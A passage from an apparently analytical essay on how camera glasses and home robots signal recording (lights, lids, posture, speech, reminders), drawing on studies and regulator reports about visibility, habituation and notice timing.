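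The low figure for the paper task matters more for homes than the higher one, because people near a robot are usually busy with something else. It also affects what a person can conclude when she sees no light. Let p be the chance, in her own estimation, that a device is recording, and let s be the chance that she would notice its light if it were. After she has seen nothing, the chance that it is recording is

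p(1 − s) / (1 − ps)

If p is 20% and s is 25%, the result is 16%, so she has learned almost nothing from the absence of a signal. If s is 76%, the result is 6%, and the absence begins to be informative. This assumes that she knows what the light is for and that it always comes on when it should.

### Lights on camera glasses

In Portnoff and colleagues' experiments, the light was indoors, about an arm's length away and pointing at the participant, conditions that glasses don't provide. In September 2026 the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, the regulator responsible for Meta in Germany, published a 53-page report on the Ray-Ban Meta glasses, which have an outward-facing white light in the frame. According to PPC Land (2026), investigators took apart the first-generation model, released in 2023, and compared how its light behaves with how the second generation's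 does.

They found that whether a bystander can see the light depends on distance, angle and surrounding brightness. Outdoors or in direct sunlight it was practically invisible. PPC Land and Nicolaus (2026), in *Datenschutzbehörde sieht bei Meta Smart Glasses Risiko für heimliche Aufnahmen*, both report that it worked only for people who stood close to the wearer and looked almost straight at the frame. Thomas Fuchs, the commissioner, had said more broadly in an interview with the broadcaster ARD that the light was too faint to be seen reliably in normal daylight, according to UC Today's *Meta Glasses Face Growing Privacy Scrutiny Across Europe*.

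The light that reaches the eye from a small recording lamp falls with the square of the distance, so a person four metres away gets a sixteenth of what a person one metre away gets. Direct sunlight is several hundred times as bright as the lighting in a typical living room, so a lamp that stands out against the frame indoors has very little contrast when the sun is shining on that frame. Most small lamps also send more of their light forwards than sideways, so they look dimmer to a person being filmed at the edge of the picture.

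While filming, the first-generation light alternates between dim and bright, and the second-generation light alternates between off and bright. The investigators thought the second pattern was somewhat easier to see because it has higher contrast.

How far away a bystander can still see the light is unclear. Nicolaus notes that the authority's report does not specify the distances and angles at which the investigators tested it. This is a weakness because another German regulator disagrees with them. The Federal Network Agency, which can ban disguised recording devices, considers the light recognisable and has declined to ban the glasses, as Nicolaus had reported in *Debatte um Smart Glasses* (2026). Both agencies could be right about different situations, since the light might be easy to see across a café table but not on a sunny beach. Measuring detection rates at different distances, in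 several kinds of light and with people who didn't know they were looking for a lamp, would do much to settle the dispute.

The Hamburg authority also says that the light alone does not inform people sufficiently, even when it comes on, and that wearers would have to add something like a pictogram or a spoken notice (quoted in Reuter, *Datenschutzbehörde warnt vor erheblichen Risiken*, 2026).

### Lights that stay dark while the camera works

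Wearers can ask Meta's AI assistant about what is in front of them, for instance to translate a menu or identify a building, and the assistant has to receive an image to answer. The most important finding for AI devices is that during such a request the first-generation light glows only dimly, and the second-generation light does not come on at all.

Google made a similar distinction in the privacy design it published for its own glasses in November 2026. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Google smart glasses privacy features cover wearers and the people around them* that the light turns on when the wearer takes a photo or video for the gallery. When the wearer asks Gemini, Google's AI model, about the scene, the glasses are instead meant to redact bystanders' faces before Gemini processes the image. Google says it keeps these images out of the user's Gemini history, AI training and ad targeting.

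| What the wearer does | Ray-Ban Meta, first generation | Ray-Ban Meta, second generation | Google's design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes a photo | Bright flash of about a second | Light comes on | Light comes on |
| Films | Alternates dim and bright | Alternates off and bright | Light comes on |
| Asks the AI about the scene | Dim glow | Dark | Redaction of faces before the AI sees the image |

Of the five sensing states, these lights indicate the one in which the wearer is storing a picture for herself. They don't reliably show whether an image is being sent elsewhere, which is the state that an AI assistant adds to ordinary photography. A bystander who knows that the light turns on during filming will naturally infer that the camera is idle when the light is off. On the second-generation Meta glasses, this inference is wrong whenever the wearer is asking the assistant about the bystander.

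There is a reasonable case for Google's approach. People would stop noticing the light sooner if it came on for every translated menu, and a bystander has less to be warned about if the glasses remove her face before doing anything else with the image. But she can't see the redaction happen, so she has to trust that it works, and it doesn't hide her clothes, companions or surroundings. Pogorelec describes the face redaction and the detection of a tampered light as design intentions, and advises organisations to test both before allowing the glasses into a room with sensitive material.

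Wearers can also block a light on purpose. Both companies have fitted sensors that should stop the camera from taking pictures when something covers the light. The Hamburg investigators showed that a wearer could defeat Meta's version, and TechRadar's *Testing confirms Meta Glasses' new firmware fixes the 'covering the light' exploit* reports that an update has since fixed the flaw. Meta had earlier told German critics that the second-generation camera switches off when the light is covered, according to Brandsit's *Meta's smart glasses are raising concerns. Germany is seeking clarification*. This is a reason to judge such safeguards by outside tests and to repeat those tests after updates, since new software can also weaken a safeguard.

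Google backs up its sensor with rules. Wearers must agree not to cover the light or record people without permission, and the company may disable the glasses of anyone who does either. Its app store bans apps that change how the light behaves, and its advertising policies ban promoting products that hide or disable recording lights. These rules should deter casual misuse, but a bystander can't enforce them and will rarely know when someone breaks them.

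A safeguard against covering the light doesn't help with the other links either. It ensures that the light is uncovered when the wearer films, but a bystander still won't see it in sunlight or from behind.

Microphones have received less attention. In 2015 Portnoff and colleagues observed that laptops gave no sign when the microphone was on. A recording light on glasses shows when the camera is taking a photo or video, but a bystander has no obvious way to tell from it whether the glasses are picking up her voice while the camera is off.

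### What wearers and bystanders think of the light

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, surveyed 525 people in mainland China, 232 as current or potential wearers of camera glasses and 293 as bystanders. Only 41.3% of the bystanders considered the recording light sufficient, and even fewer of the wearers did (35.3%). The reasons respondents chose closely match the links in the chain.

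| Why the light is inadequate | Bystanders | Wearers | Link that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small and easily overlooked | 41.6% | 43.1% | Attended to |
| Invisible in bright surroundings | 38.6% | 34.1% | In view |
| Meaningless to people who don't know it | 37.5% | 43.5% | Understood |
| Can be covered on purpose | 41.3% | 30.6% | In view |

These four reasons don't include the possibility that the light may stay off while the camera is working. Many people may not know that this can happen.

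The survey records opinions, so it can't show how many people would have spotted a light in the street. If anything, its results probably overstate how well the light works. Before answering, every participant saw photographs with the light's position marked and read an explanation of what it signals, although fewer than one in twenty of the bystanders had ever used such glasses. The sample was also highly educated, with more than 80% holding at least a bachelor's degree.

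People's answers also depended on how the question was asked. Although 41.3% of bystanders called the light sufficient, only 6.1% thought it was enough by itself when they could choose additional kinds of notice. Presumably many of those who called it sufficient meant that it was tolerable when nothing else was offered. Participants who knew the glasses better rated the light higher, but even current users rated it only around the middle of the scale.

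Bystanders and wearers wanted different improvements. Bystanders most often chose sound (71.7%), followed by a more conspicuous visual signal (60.8%). Among wearers, 58.6% chose sound, but slightly more (59.7%) favoured telling people themselves. Only 34.5% of bystanders wanted a spoken notice from the wearer, while 41.3% wanted an alert on their own phone, compared with 24.6% of wearers. One plausible explanation is that a spoken notice depends on the wearer remembering and being honest, and bystanders have no reason to count on either from a stranger.

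Bystanders also wanted information that a recording light on glasses can't convey. Wang and colleagues asked about five kinds: the purpose of a recording, its content, whether the wearer would share it, how long the wearer would keep it, and whether an AI would analyse it. Bystanders and wearers disagreed most about sharing. In an imagined encounter with strangers at a gym, bystanders' demand for this information exceeded wearers' willingness to give it by about one point on a seven-point scale.

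In a second study, Wang and colleagues had pairs of researchers and experienced users assess twelve ways of protecting bystanders. Signals that made people more aware of recording also disrupted the social situation. Bellotti and Sellen had found the same conflict with their common-room monitor.

### From laptops and glasses to robots

A recording light can be easier to see on a robot than on a pair of glasses. A robot has room for a larger lamp, a battery that can power it, and several sides on which to mount it. Robots also work mostly indoors, where sunlight is less of a problem. Their lights should therefore be larger than the one on a pair of sunglasses.

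The other links are harder. A laptop user faces her webcam, and the red mark appeared on the screen she was already watching. People don't watch a robot all day. It turns away, works behind them and passes through rooms while they cook or sleep, so noticing its light is closer to the paper task, in which five of 98 people noticed the light. A lamp visible from every side would help a guest who looks up, but not one who is blind or has her back to the robot.

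Understanding is likely to suffer most, because a robot has more states to show and visitors bring habits from other devices. On an iPhone, an orange dot means an app is using the microphone, and a green dot means it is using the camera. Astro's blue light and an Echo's red one use different conventions. A guest who sees a coloured ring on a humanoid's head could interpret it by any of these conventions, at least one of which would mislead her.

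Before selling a robot, its maker could test how often people miss or misunderstand the recording light. It could invite people who have never seen the robot to spend an hour in a room with it, turn the light on while they are busy with something else, and ask them afterwards what happened and what it meant. The test should include periods when the robot is sending images without storing them, and the maker should publish the distances, angles and lighting used. Only people who can say what the robot was doing should count as successes, because the red camera on the laptop screen would have easily passed a test of noticing alone.

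## Signals made with the body: shutters, posture, gaze and speech

Besides lighting a lamp, a robot can show whether it is observing by turning its head to the wall, closing a lid over its lens, leaving the room, returning to its charging dock or saying that it has stopped recording. People know what most of these actions mean when another person does something similar, so a visitor may understand them without learning a colour code.

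Some of these actions also stop a sensor from working, which a lamp can't do. *Privacy Communication Patterns for Domestic Robots* (Windl, Leusmann and colleagues, 2024) calls such a signal an "intervention", and one that only informs people an "awareness mechanism". A lid over the lens is an intervention because it blocks the view whether or not anybody sees it close. A spoken "I'm not listening now" is an awareness mechanism, and its reliability depends on the software that controls it.

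### What people infer from a robot's posture

Every one of these signals can mislead someone who interprets it as she would interpret a person's behaviour.

| What the observer sees | What she is likely to infer | When she would be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Head turned to the wall | It can't see me | The lens has a wide angle, or there is another camera on the body |
| Lid closed over the lens | It has stopped sensing | The microphones are still on |
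| Arms hanging, body slumped | It is switched off | Only the motors have stopped |
| Robot leaving the room | It can't see or hear me | Its microphones pick up speech through the door |
| Robot on its dock | It is resting | It is uploading the day's footage |
| Robot saying it is not listening | The microphones are off | The statement is false or out of date |

A robot can turn its head away from someone and still have them in view, because a camera covers half its field of view on either side of the direction in which it points. With a 70° field of view, the head needs to turn only 35° to lose someone who was in the centre of the picture. With a 180° fisheye lens, it has to turn more than 90°. NEO has fisheye cameras, so a guest who sees its face in profile may well still be in the picture.

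People do seem to draw such conclusions. Windl and colleagues cite interviews by Lee and colleagues in which people assumed that a humanoid's camera worked like human eyes and could not see behind the robot. Nilgar, Dietrich and Van Laerhoven (2026), in *For You, Not for Everyone*, cite a study by Yang and colleagues in which people worried less about a robot observing them when it turned its back. They would be wrong to worry less if the robot had a rear camera, and a maker could exploit this reaction by painting eyes that look away from people while the camera still points at them.

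An experiment by Nilgar and colleagues shows how unsure people can be about why a robot turns. They gave 40 adults a short Japanese lesson with a robot tutor. During the lesson, another person came in and sat about two metres away. The robot then made two rude remarks about the learner's pronunciation and handwriting. It spoke them aloud to half the learners. For the other half, it scanned the room, turned its body and screen away from the bystander, and displayed the remarks silently.

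Learners rated the robot that turned away 5.84 out of 7 for privacy awareness, compared with 3.36 for the other robot. All 20 learners in the first group reported that the robot had looked around, but only 12 thought it had noticed the other person, and one wrote that it turned its face "for no reason". Six of the 20 in the other group also reported that their robot had looked around, although it never scanned the room. These learners sat half a metre from the robot and had little else to watch.

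By turning away, the robot hid its screen from the bystander and protected the learner. But it first had to find the bystander's face with its camera, so the turn did not protect her, and she would have been wrong to take it as a courtesy to her.

### Eighty-six ways to show that a sensor is off

Windl and colleagues first studied how a robot's abilities affect people's concern about privacy. They asked 90 people to rate 12 imagined assistants, described only in words, ranging from a fixed device to a machine that could go anywhere in the house and handle objects. Concern rose with mobility and with the ability to turn and handle things, and mobility had the larger effect. People said they could keep a stationary assistant away from anything private, but one wrote that if an assistant could change floors, "there is no safe place in the house".

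The researchers then held three focus groups with 22 people in all. They showed them a range of robots and asked them to consider two scenes in which someone might want both help and privacy. In one, a person discussed medical files with a doctor at the kitchen table, and in the other, a person got ready in the bathroom while complaining about the day. Working in pairs, the participants sketched as many ways as they could for a robot to show the state of its camera, microphone and internet connection. After merging duplicates, the researchers had 86 patterns, of which 33 were interventions and 53 were awareness mechanisms. Twenty-eight of the patterns concerned the camera, 27 the microphone, 21 the internet connection and 10 all three.

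Some interventions were familiar, such as a camera shutter or a switch. Others had the robot detach its own microphone, remove its head, or shut itself in a soundproof box that blocks Wi-Fi. Two participants proposed self-destruction, and a third defended the idea, arguing that a robot with so many capabilities needs very strong limits. For awareness mechanisms, participants suggested that the robot could cover its eyes, cross its arms to show that the Wi-Fi was off, let its arms fall, flicker the lights in the room, or speak.

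The line between the two kinds is not entirely clear. The list includes a robot covering its ears with its hands as an intervention, but a hand only muffles a microphone, and the robot's microphones may not be in its ears.

Participants thought that awareness mechanisms required more trust in the manufacturer. Several wanted barriers that the robot could not undo, such as a box locked from the outside. They also recognised that a robot in a box can't do the laundry, and that one with its camera, microphone and internet connection all off is hard to call back. They disagreed about humanlike gestures. One imagined telling a robot with its hands over its eyes, "Just turn off your camera, dude!", while others found such gestures intuitive or fun.

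Windl and colleagues recruited 1,720 people online to compare the patterns, about 20 for each. Each person read a one-sentence description of a pattern and rated it on eight 100-point scales, including how noticeable and understandable it was, how far they trusted that the sensor was really off, and how much they would like their own robot to use it. Most patterns scored about equally well, and a cluster analysis put 80 of the 86 in a single group. The researchers conclude that the best choice depends on the situation. Focus group participants had already given examples, such as using sound when the robot is under the sofa or in another room.

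The scores may be even partly because each sentence included the pattern's meaning, for instance that the robot did something "to signal" that its camera was deactivated. People could judge whether this seemed sensible, but they could not misread it as a guest might. Twenty ratings per pattern also allow only rough comparisons. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points (an illustrative figure), two patterns would have to differ by about 16 points before the difference was statistically clear.

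All the patterns in the survey showed that something was turned off, such as the camera or the internet connection, so the camera patterns don't work while a robot is using its camera. A guest would learn more from the internet patterns. If the robot visibly unplugs its only network connection, no remote operator can be watching through the robot.

### Lids, hinges and cut power

Do, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Physically-intuitive Privacy and Security*, argue that people trust a privacy control more when they can understand it from everyday physics. Everyone knows that an opaque cover blocks a view, but few people can tell what happens inside a speaker when they press mute. They recommend that a sensor start only when a person deliberately does something physical, and stop by itself when she has finished. She should also be able to perceive the sensor's state, and the mechanism should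 guarantee that what she perceives is true.

The paper illustrates these principles with three prototypes. One is a webcam cover that Do, Park and colleagues had already described in *Smart Webcam Cover* (2021). A film over the lens is opaque unless a current runs through it, so it stays opaque if the battery runs down. The film clears only if the webcam's light is on and the user presses a button, and it turns opaque again when the light goes out.

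Candid Mic is a smart-speaker microphone in a hinged case, powered by solar cells. Opening the case connects the cells to the microphone through wiring visible at the hinge, and closing it breaks the connection. A small patch looks green when there is power and magenta when there is none. Unlike the webcam cover, Candid Mic stays on until someone closes it. The last prototype is a contactless tag, like those in door passes, with a gap in its antenna. Pressing the tag pushes red conductive ink across the gap, and the ink retreats when the user lets go.

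In separate experiments with 20, 16 and 17 people, participants trusted each prototype more than its ordinary equivalent. Trust meant believing that the sensor would capture data, or the tag would release it, only when the user wanted. Participants judged the webcam cover from videos. Fifteen of the 20 rated it higher than a manual cover for being closed when they wanted it closed, and three rated it lower. Participants did not think it blocked the view any better.

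A dishonest device could earn the same ratings. Do and colleagues point out that a hidden capacitor could keep Candid Mic running after its case had closed, and they warn of "privacy theater", in which a dramatic control protects nobody. The experiments show that visible mechanisms reassure people, but only inspecting the circuit could show whether that reassurance is justified.

The paper also deliberately leaves out devices that belong to someone else, so it doesn't cover the guest's situation. According to Do and colleagues, Ahmad, Farzan, Kapadia and Lee introduced the earlier idea of "tangible privacy" in 2020, arguing that controls people can touch, operate and understand should ease bystanders' concerns about other people's devices. Ahmad and colleagues later proposed a smart speaker that exposes a disconnected microphone cable when muted. A visitor could see that the microphone was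 disconnected, but she would still depend on the owner to mute the speaker.

*Ask Before It Tells* (Yoon, 2026) describes a bedside robot called Nuni that has a similar barrier in its face. Nuni is a consumer security camera with a paper face, and the lens serves as its pupil. It looks for signs of distress and is meant to ask the person whether she is all right before it alerts anyone. When someone shows it a palm, Nuni is designed to turn its head to the wall and retract its lens like a closing eye. A guest who knew the gesture could use it without an app.

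This behaviour exists only as a specification so far. Yoon tested the recognition software on recorded clips and the control software with simulated events, and the robot made none of its expressive movements in the trials. Nobody has tested whether people would take the turned head and closed eye to mean that Nuni is not watching.

Nuni's eyelid may confuse people, partly because it also expresses the robot's mood. It is two-thirds open during ordinary monitoring, drops to half when the robot stands down after an answer, and blinks now and then to reassure someone waiting for help. A person in bed could easily think a drowsy-looking robot has stopped watching. The privacy state also ends on a timeout, so the eye can open again without anyone asking, contrary to Do and colleagues' advice that only a person should restart a sensor. The timeout is presumably a compromise, because a robot facing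 the wall can't see anyone collapse.

### People who cannot see the signal

Neither a closed eye nor a lamp helps a guest who is blind. For *I was Confused by It; It was Confused by Me*, Bhat and Zhao (2022) interviewed 17 Americans with visual impairments, 13 of them blind, about vacuum robots, delivery robots and drones. As bystanders, they could not see whether a machine had a camera or was capturing them. One man found it especially distressing "that somebody else is watching you when you can't be watching them".

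All 17 interviewees suggested that robots should make distinctive sounds, but as a warning that a robot was approaching, so the interviews don't show what sound, if any, they would want as a signal of recording. For privacy, Bhat and Zhao recommend telling people which sensors a robot has, what area the sensors cover, whether the person is in that area, and why the robot is collecting data. Speech or a message on the person's phone could convey all this, but a beep couldn't.

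Adding sound does not suit everyone. One participant was highly sensitive to it, and Bhat and Zhao suggest vibration or texture for people like him. Another pointed out that people with visual impairments already rely on surrounding sounds to find their way along a pavement. For people with low vision, Bhat and Zhao recommend bigger, brighter lights that use blinking patterns instead of colours, which would also help colour-blind people.

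As bystanders, the participants had mostly encountered delivery robots and drones, so their answers are only a rough guide to what a blind guest would need from a humanoid in a friend's flat. She could feel whether the shutter on a smart display was closed, but she could hardly check a walking robot's face by hand. A shutter that clicked or whirred as it moved would help. In the webcam study, one participant noticed that the motor in an early version of the cover would alert people who couldn't see it.

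In *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication*, Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues (2026) measured how much speech and gesture add to light signals. They mounted a small humanoid on a wheeled robot, had it speak, point and turn its head, and compared these signals with a strip of lights on the base. Ninety-seven people judged videos online, and 139 museum visitors watched the real robot.

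| Message | Understood from speech, gesture and gaze | Understood from lights |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for attention | 85% | 39% |
| About to turn | 77% | 33% |
| Reporting an error | 91% | 77% |

The lights worked best for errors, presumably because people already associate red with faults. No such convention exists for "a stranger is watching through this camera", so a light would probably work less well for that. The robot's signals were also harder to understand in person. The average share of correct answers fell from 65% online to 35% in the museum, and the drop was largest for lights.

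Much of the advantage seems to come from the words. With the robot stuck behind an obstacle, 54% of people classified its message as an error when it spoke and 28% when it only gestured, because many took the gestures for a request for attention. With the red light, 77% chose "error", though treating that as the right answer was perhaps unfair when the robot was asking someone to clear its path. None of the messages concerned sensing. Sounds also cued the museum visitors to watch, so the experiment measured whether people understood the messages, not whether a busy person would notice them.

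Speech can describe a sensing state more specifically than posture can. For example, a robot can say "an employee is now watching through my cameras", which it has no posture to express. But speech lasts only a few seconds, so a guest who arrives five minutes later will miss it, though she can still see a lid or a lamp.

Combining signals helps some people far more than others. Suppose a hearing guest has an 80% chance of catching a spoken notice and a 25% chance of noticing a lamp, and the two chances are independent. She catches at least one 85% of the time (1 − 0.2 × 0.75), so the lamp adds only five percentage points. The lamp raises a deaf guest's chance from zero to 25%, but it doesn't help a blind guest, who relies entirely on the spoken notice.

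### Whether a physical signal lasts longer

A shutter seems likely to withstand habituation better than a light, at least in the protection it gives. A closed, opaque shutter blocks the camera even if the owner hasn't thought about it for months.

People often forget to close manual shutters. Before designing their webcam cover, Do and colleagues surveyed 200 Americans who already used some kind of cover, and 61.5% could recall a specific recent occasion when they had left the lens uncovered and would have wanted it covered. The figure doesn't show how often each person forgot, and it leaves out anyone who never noticed the lapse. The respondents were also people who cared enough to cover their webcams.

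One interviewee was content to cover the lens eight or nine times out of ten. Someone who covers it nine times out of ten and makes ten video calls a week would leave it open at least once in about 65% of weeks (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

A good reason to keep a shutter closed by default is that people quickly notice when they have forgotten to open it. Someone who forgets before a video call sees a black picture and corrects the mistake within seconds. If she forgets to close the shutter afterwards, nothing reminds her, and it may stay open for days. She can't make that second mistake if the shutter closes itself and only a person can open it.

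A few of the prospective owners whom Bell and colleagues interviewed wanted this kind of control over a robot, by covering or unplugging its sensors. Their paper also cites a proposal by Callander and colleagues that social robots' cameras should be off by default. A robot that navigates by camera needs it uncovered while working, but a lid could close automatically when the robot docks. If the robot works for three hours a day, the lid would block the camera for the other 21, even if nobody in the flat ever looked at the lid.

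During those three hours the lid is open and indicates little more than a "camera on" light would. There is no good evidence that people would keep noticing it for longer than they notice a light. Participants in the webcam study found a sliding cover easier to notice than a film that changed from clear to opaque, but they were watching short videos of something new. Do and colleagues ask whether people would habituate to the cover's movements and sounds, but leave the question to a longer trial. Habituation theory suggests they would. If the lid also blinked to make the robot look friendly, people would probably learn to ignore it sooner.

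A button that opens the shutter has an advantage over a light because the owner has to press it each time the camera starts. But after several hundred times, she may press it without thinking, and a guest in the next room won't know that she has.

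## Keeping a signal noticeable over months

People stop noticing a robot's lights and lids because they learn nothing new from them. To counter this, the robot can signal only when its sensing state changes, so that each signal carries new information. It can vary the form of its signals or leave longer gaps between them, both of which should slow habituation. It can save its signals for events that people care about, so that anyone who ignores one misses something that matters to them. It can wait for somebody to respond before it continues, and it can report afterwards what it sensed, in case nobody looked up at the time.

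Researchers have tried most of these methods on computers and phones, but their experiments lasted minutes, days or at most a few weeks.

### Which events to announce

A robot can't announce every use of its sensors. *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017) logged the phones of 203 people for about six weeks and counted 96 million requests by apps for sensitive data, roughly one every six seconds per person. *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), a one-week study of 36 phone users, suggests that to limit habituation, a phone should not ask people about requests that they expect, can reverse or don't mind.

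By this test, a robot doesn't need to announce that it is using its cameras to cross the kitchen, since everyone expects that. It should announce when a remote operator joins, because a guest doesn't expect it and can't undo what the operator has seen. The same seems to apply when someone new comes within range, the robot enters a room for the first time, or the maker starts using the data for something new.

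The last of these involves no change in the sensors, so a recording light can't show it. The legal scholar Ryan Calo gave a similar example in a post for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2011). An email service might have to warn users when a message is about to turn 180 days old, because the authorities could then get it with only a subpoena.

To announce a new person, the robot must be able to recognise everyone who isn't new, which probably means storing the residents' faces. Using the doorbell as a trigger, or letting the owner tell the robot that a guest is coming, would be less intrusive, but either method will miss some people.

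### Making someone respond first

In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) tested features that draw attention to the one line in a dialog box that matters. Some only changed the colours, while others disabled the risky button until the user had waited a few seconds, swept the mouse across the line or retyped it.

In one experiment, people who thought they were reviewing online games were shown a fake request to install software. With an ordinary dialog box, 63% agreed when the publisher was listed as "Microsoft" and 61% when it was "Miicr0s0ft". When they had to retype the publisher's name, 60% still agreed for "Microsoft" but only 32% for "Miicr0s0ft".

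Bravo-Lillo and colleagues also tested the features in the experiment on whether people notice when a familiar box changes. With the ordinary box, only 14% noticed at once. Yellow text on black did no better, at 15%. With the features that delayed people, 44% to 74% noticed at once, and retyping had the highest rate. People took a median of 37 seconds to sweep the mouse the first time, but this fell below five seconds with practice.

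In a follow-up, *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues found that more repetition reduced noticing with the ordinary box, but not when either of two features made people interact with the line itself. In *Replication* (2019), Busse, Fahl and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with the same software.

| Boxes seen before the change | Ordinary, 2014 | Ordinary, 2019 | Sweep, 2014 | Sweep, 2019 |
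|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 28% | 58% | 55% |
| 3 | 40% | 22% | 58% | 44% |
| 20 | 21% | 15% | 55% | 37% |

People still habituated somewhat to the sweep the second time, but after 20 boxes it still worked more than twice as well as the ordinary design.

Busse and colleagues also ran a new experiment with 1,236 people. Some participants earned 2.5 or 10 cents for each properly signed message they accepted, and lost everything they had earned if they accepted one from an unknown sender. Their error rate was 12 to 14 percentage points lower than that of people with no money at stake. In this experiment the sweep cancelled nearly all the effect of the extra repetition, so the evidence on how well the sweep's effect lasts is mixed.

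A robot could use the same method on its owner by waiting, before an operator's session, for her to say which rooms the operator may see. This works because she wants the chore done and has to answer first. It doesn't work with guests, because they haven't asked the robot for anything it could withhold until they respond.

### Reminders and summaries on phones

The best field evidence on summaries comes from *Your Location has been Shared 5,398 Times!* (Almuhimedi, Schaub and colleagues, 2015), which followed 23 Android users for 22 days. After a week of logging, the participants got access to a permission manager, a screen where they could stop an app from using their location, contacts and so on. On the third day 39% of them opened it, but within a few days fewer than 10% did.

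For the last eight days, participants also received one full-screen message a day, at a random time between 11 a.m. and 8 p.m., showing how many apps had used one kind of data and how many times in total. Each of the four kinds of data came up twice, four days apart. Participants opened the permission manager in response to 42% of the 125 messages. They withdrew 122 permissions in that period, 95 of them when responding to a message. The eight people interviewed afterwards all said the numbers had caught their attention. One of them, on learning that apps had used his location 4,182 times, said it felt like "being followed by my own phone".

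The second message about the same kind of data worked less well than the first.

| Response | First message | Second message |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the permission manager | 23 of 41 | 11 of 41 |
| Chose to keep sharing | 5 of 41 | 12 of 41 |
| Ignored it | 13 of 41 | 18 of 41 |

Habituation is a plausible explanation for this. Almuhimedi and colleagues suggest another, that people's preferences had not changed in four days. The second message would also usually have shown smaller numbers, because it covered only those four days while the first covered at least two weeks, and participants were more likely to act on large numbers. The researchers leave open whether such messages would keep working in the long run.

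A robot's weekly summary might read, "An employee watched through the cameras three times, for 50 minutes in all, in the kitchen and hall." The owner could change a setting in response, but the summary would come too late for a guest who had already gone home.

Phone makers have used periodic reminders on a far larger scale. An iPhone occasionally shows its owner a notice that an app has been using her location in the background, with a choice of whether to keep allowing it. According to a reply to a developer on Apple's forum, the first reminder appears a few days after the app gets permission and starts using it. In another thread, *Advice on Keep Location Always permissions*, an Apple engineer says that nobody can predict later reminders, but that they respond to changes in how the app uses location and tend to come sooner when the user travels.

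Android 10 introduced a stricter limit. According to Android's *Background location access reminder*, each app triggers only one reminder, when it first uses location in the background. The user sees at most one reminder a day and any others wait in a queue, so three take 72 hours to appear. This should prevent fatigue, although a user who misses an app's reminder won't get another for that app.

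There is little data on whether these reminders work. MacRumors' *New Figures Suggest Apple's Location Privacy Controls in iOS 13 Are Working* (2020) reports figures from Location Sciences, a firm that analyses location data for marketers. In the months after Apple released iOS 13, which added a map to the reminder, the amount of location data that apps collected in the background fell by 68%, and the amount they collected while in use fell by 24%. But the same release gave users new choices about sharing location, so the declines can't be attributed to the reminder alone.

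Even if the reminder caused much of the fall, that doesn't mean people kept noticing it. An iPhone user who changes the setting once has solved the problem for that app, even if she ignores every later reminder. A reminder attached to a lasting setting is therefore much less vulnerable to habituation than a light that someone must notice every time.

### Choosing the moment

The timing of a notice can matter as much as its appearance, according to *A Scoping Review and Guidelines on Privacy Policy's Visualization* (2026), because the notice competes with whatever the person is doing. Almuhimedi and colleagues describe a participant who was out running when a message covered her running app, and who dismissed it in confusion. They also cite an experiment by Adjerid and colleagues in which a 15-second delay between a privacy notice and the related choice undid the notice's effect. So a robot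 should announce an operator just before the session starts, while people can still object or leave the room.

Vance worked with Google's Chrome team to find better moments for warnings, such as when a video has just ended or a page is loading, according to the security company Pindrop's report of a talk he gave. Users were significantly less likely to ignore warnings at those moments. A robot could wait for a pause in the conversation before announcing a new use of data, but it shouldn't delay announcing an operator's arrival unless the operator also waits.

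Recent studies have tested ways to automate these decisions. *HeadRoom* (2026) estimates whether a wearer's eyes or ears are free and sends a notification to the free one. Its test measured how quickly people detected brief signals while watching videos, so it doesn't show whether they would take in a sentence about an operator. *Non-urgent Messages Do Not Jump into My Headset Suddenly!* (2026) tested a mixed-reality headset that sorts messages by urgency. Its 18 participants noticed about as many messages as when every message appeared in the middle of their view, and reported less mental workload and frustration. They preferred the sorted version even when it made some mistakes. For privacy notices, however, underrating urgency is worse than overrating it. If the robot treats a new use of data as urgent, it annoys people, but if it treats a notice about an operator as unimportant, someone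 may undress in front of a stranger.

Wang and colleagues propose adapting the method of protection to the place. Camera glasses would use unobtrusive signals in public, let people negotiate in semi-public places, and protect bystanders automatically in sensitive ones. A robot could similarly close its shutter at the bathroom door, because nobody's privacy there should depend on noticing an announcement.

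### Visceral notice

Most of these notices use words or symbols. In *Against notice skepticism in privacy (and elsewhere)* (2012), Calo argues for exploring "visceral" notice, which informs people through their experience of a product. For example, a law might require phone cameras to make a shutter sound. It might also encourage websites to look more formal wherever they collect personal information, because formality makes people more guarded. Calo's 2011 post compares this approach with adding engine noise to silent electric cars.

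A robot could offer something similar when an operator joins. If it normally speaks in a synthetic voice, the operator could speak through it in his own voice, greeting the people in the room and telling them when he leaves. A stranger's voice would probably make them feel that someone was there, which a coloured ring might not.

Visceral notice can wear off too. Engine noise keeps alerting pedestrians for years, partly because it changes as a car approaches and partly because ignoring it can get them hurt. A shutter sound is the same every time and usually has no consequences, so habituation theory predicts that people will learn to ignore it. The sound also conveys little detail, since it indicates that a phone has taken a picture but not where the picture is going. Companies can also use design to make people feel unobserved rather than watched, and a robot's friendly face may have that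 effect without anyone intending it. Calo claims only that the idea "is worthy of further study" before regulators give up on notice.

### Ninety days with three schedules

The habituation curve allows a rough comparison of schedules. Suppose a robot works every day for 90 days, and an event the owner would want to know about happens every fifth day, 18 times in all. A remote operator joins eight times, someone new visits six times, the robot enters a new room twice, and the maker starts using the data for a new purpose twice.

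The first design is a light that comes on when the robot leaves its dock in the morning and stays on until it returns. In the second, the robot announces at eight every morning that its cameras are on. In the third, the robot speaks only when one of the 18 events happens, and names the event.

For the announcements, let the owner's chance of noticing start at 0.90, with a floor of 0.10 and a k of 0.05, as in the earlier example. For the light, let it start at 0.25, roughly the average in the webcam experiment, with a floor of 0.02 and the same k. Let two weeks without a signal again restore 30% of the drop. If r is the chance of noticing one signal, and the next comes d days later, then

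r_after = r_min + (r − r_min)e^(−k)

r_next = r_0 − (r_0 − r_after) × 0.7^(d/14)

The first line applies the habituation from one more exposure, and the second applies the recovery. For example, the chance of noticing the signal drops from 0.90 to 0.861 after the first event announcement, then rises to 0.866 over five quiet days. Repeating this for 90 days gives the following totals.

| | Constant light | Daily announcement | Event announcement |
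|---|---|---|---|
| Signals given | 90 | 90 | 18 |
| Signals noticed | 11 | 41 | 14 |
| Spoken interruptions | 0 | 90 | 18 |
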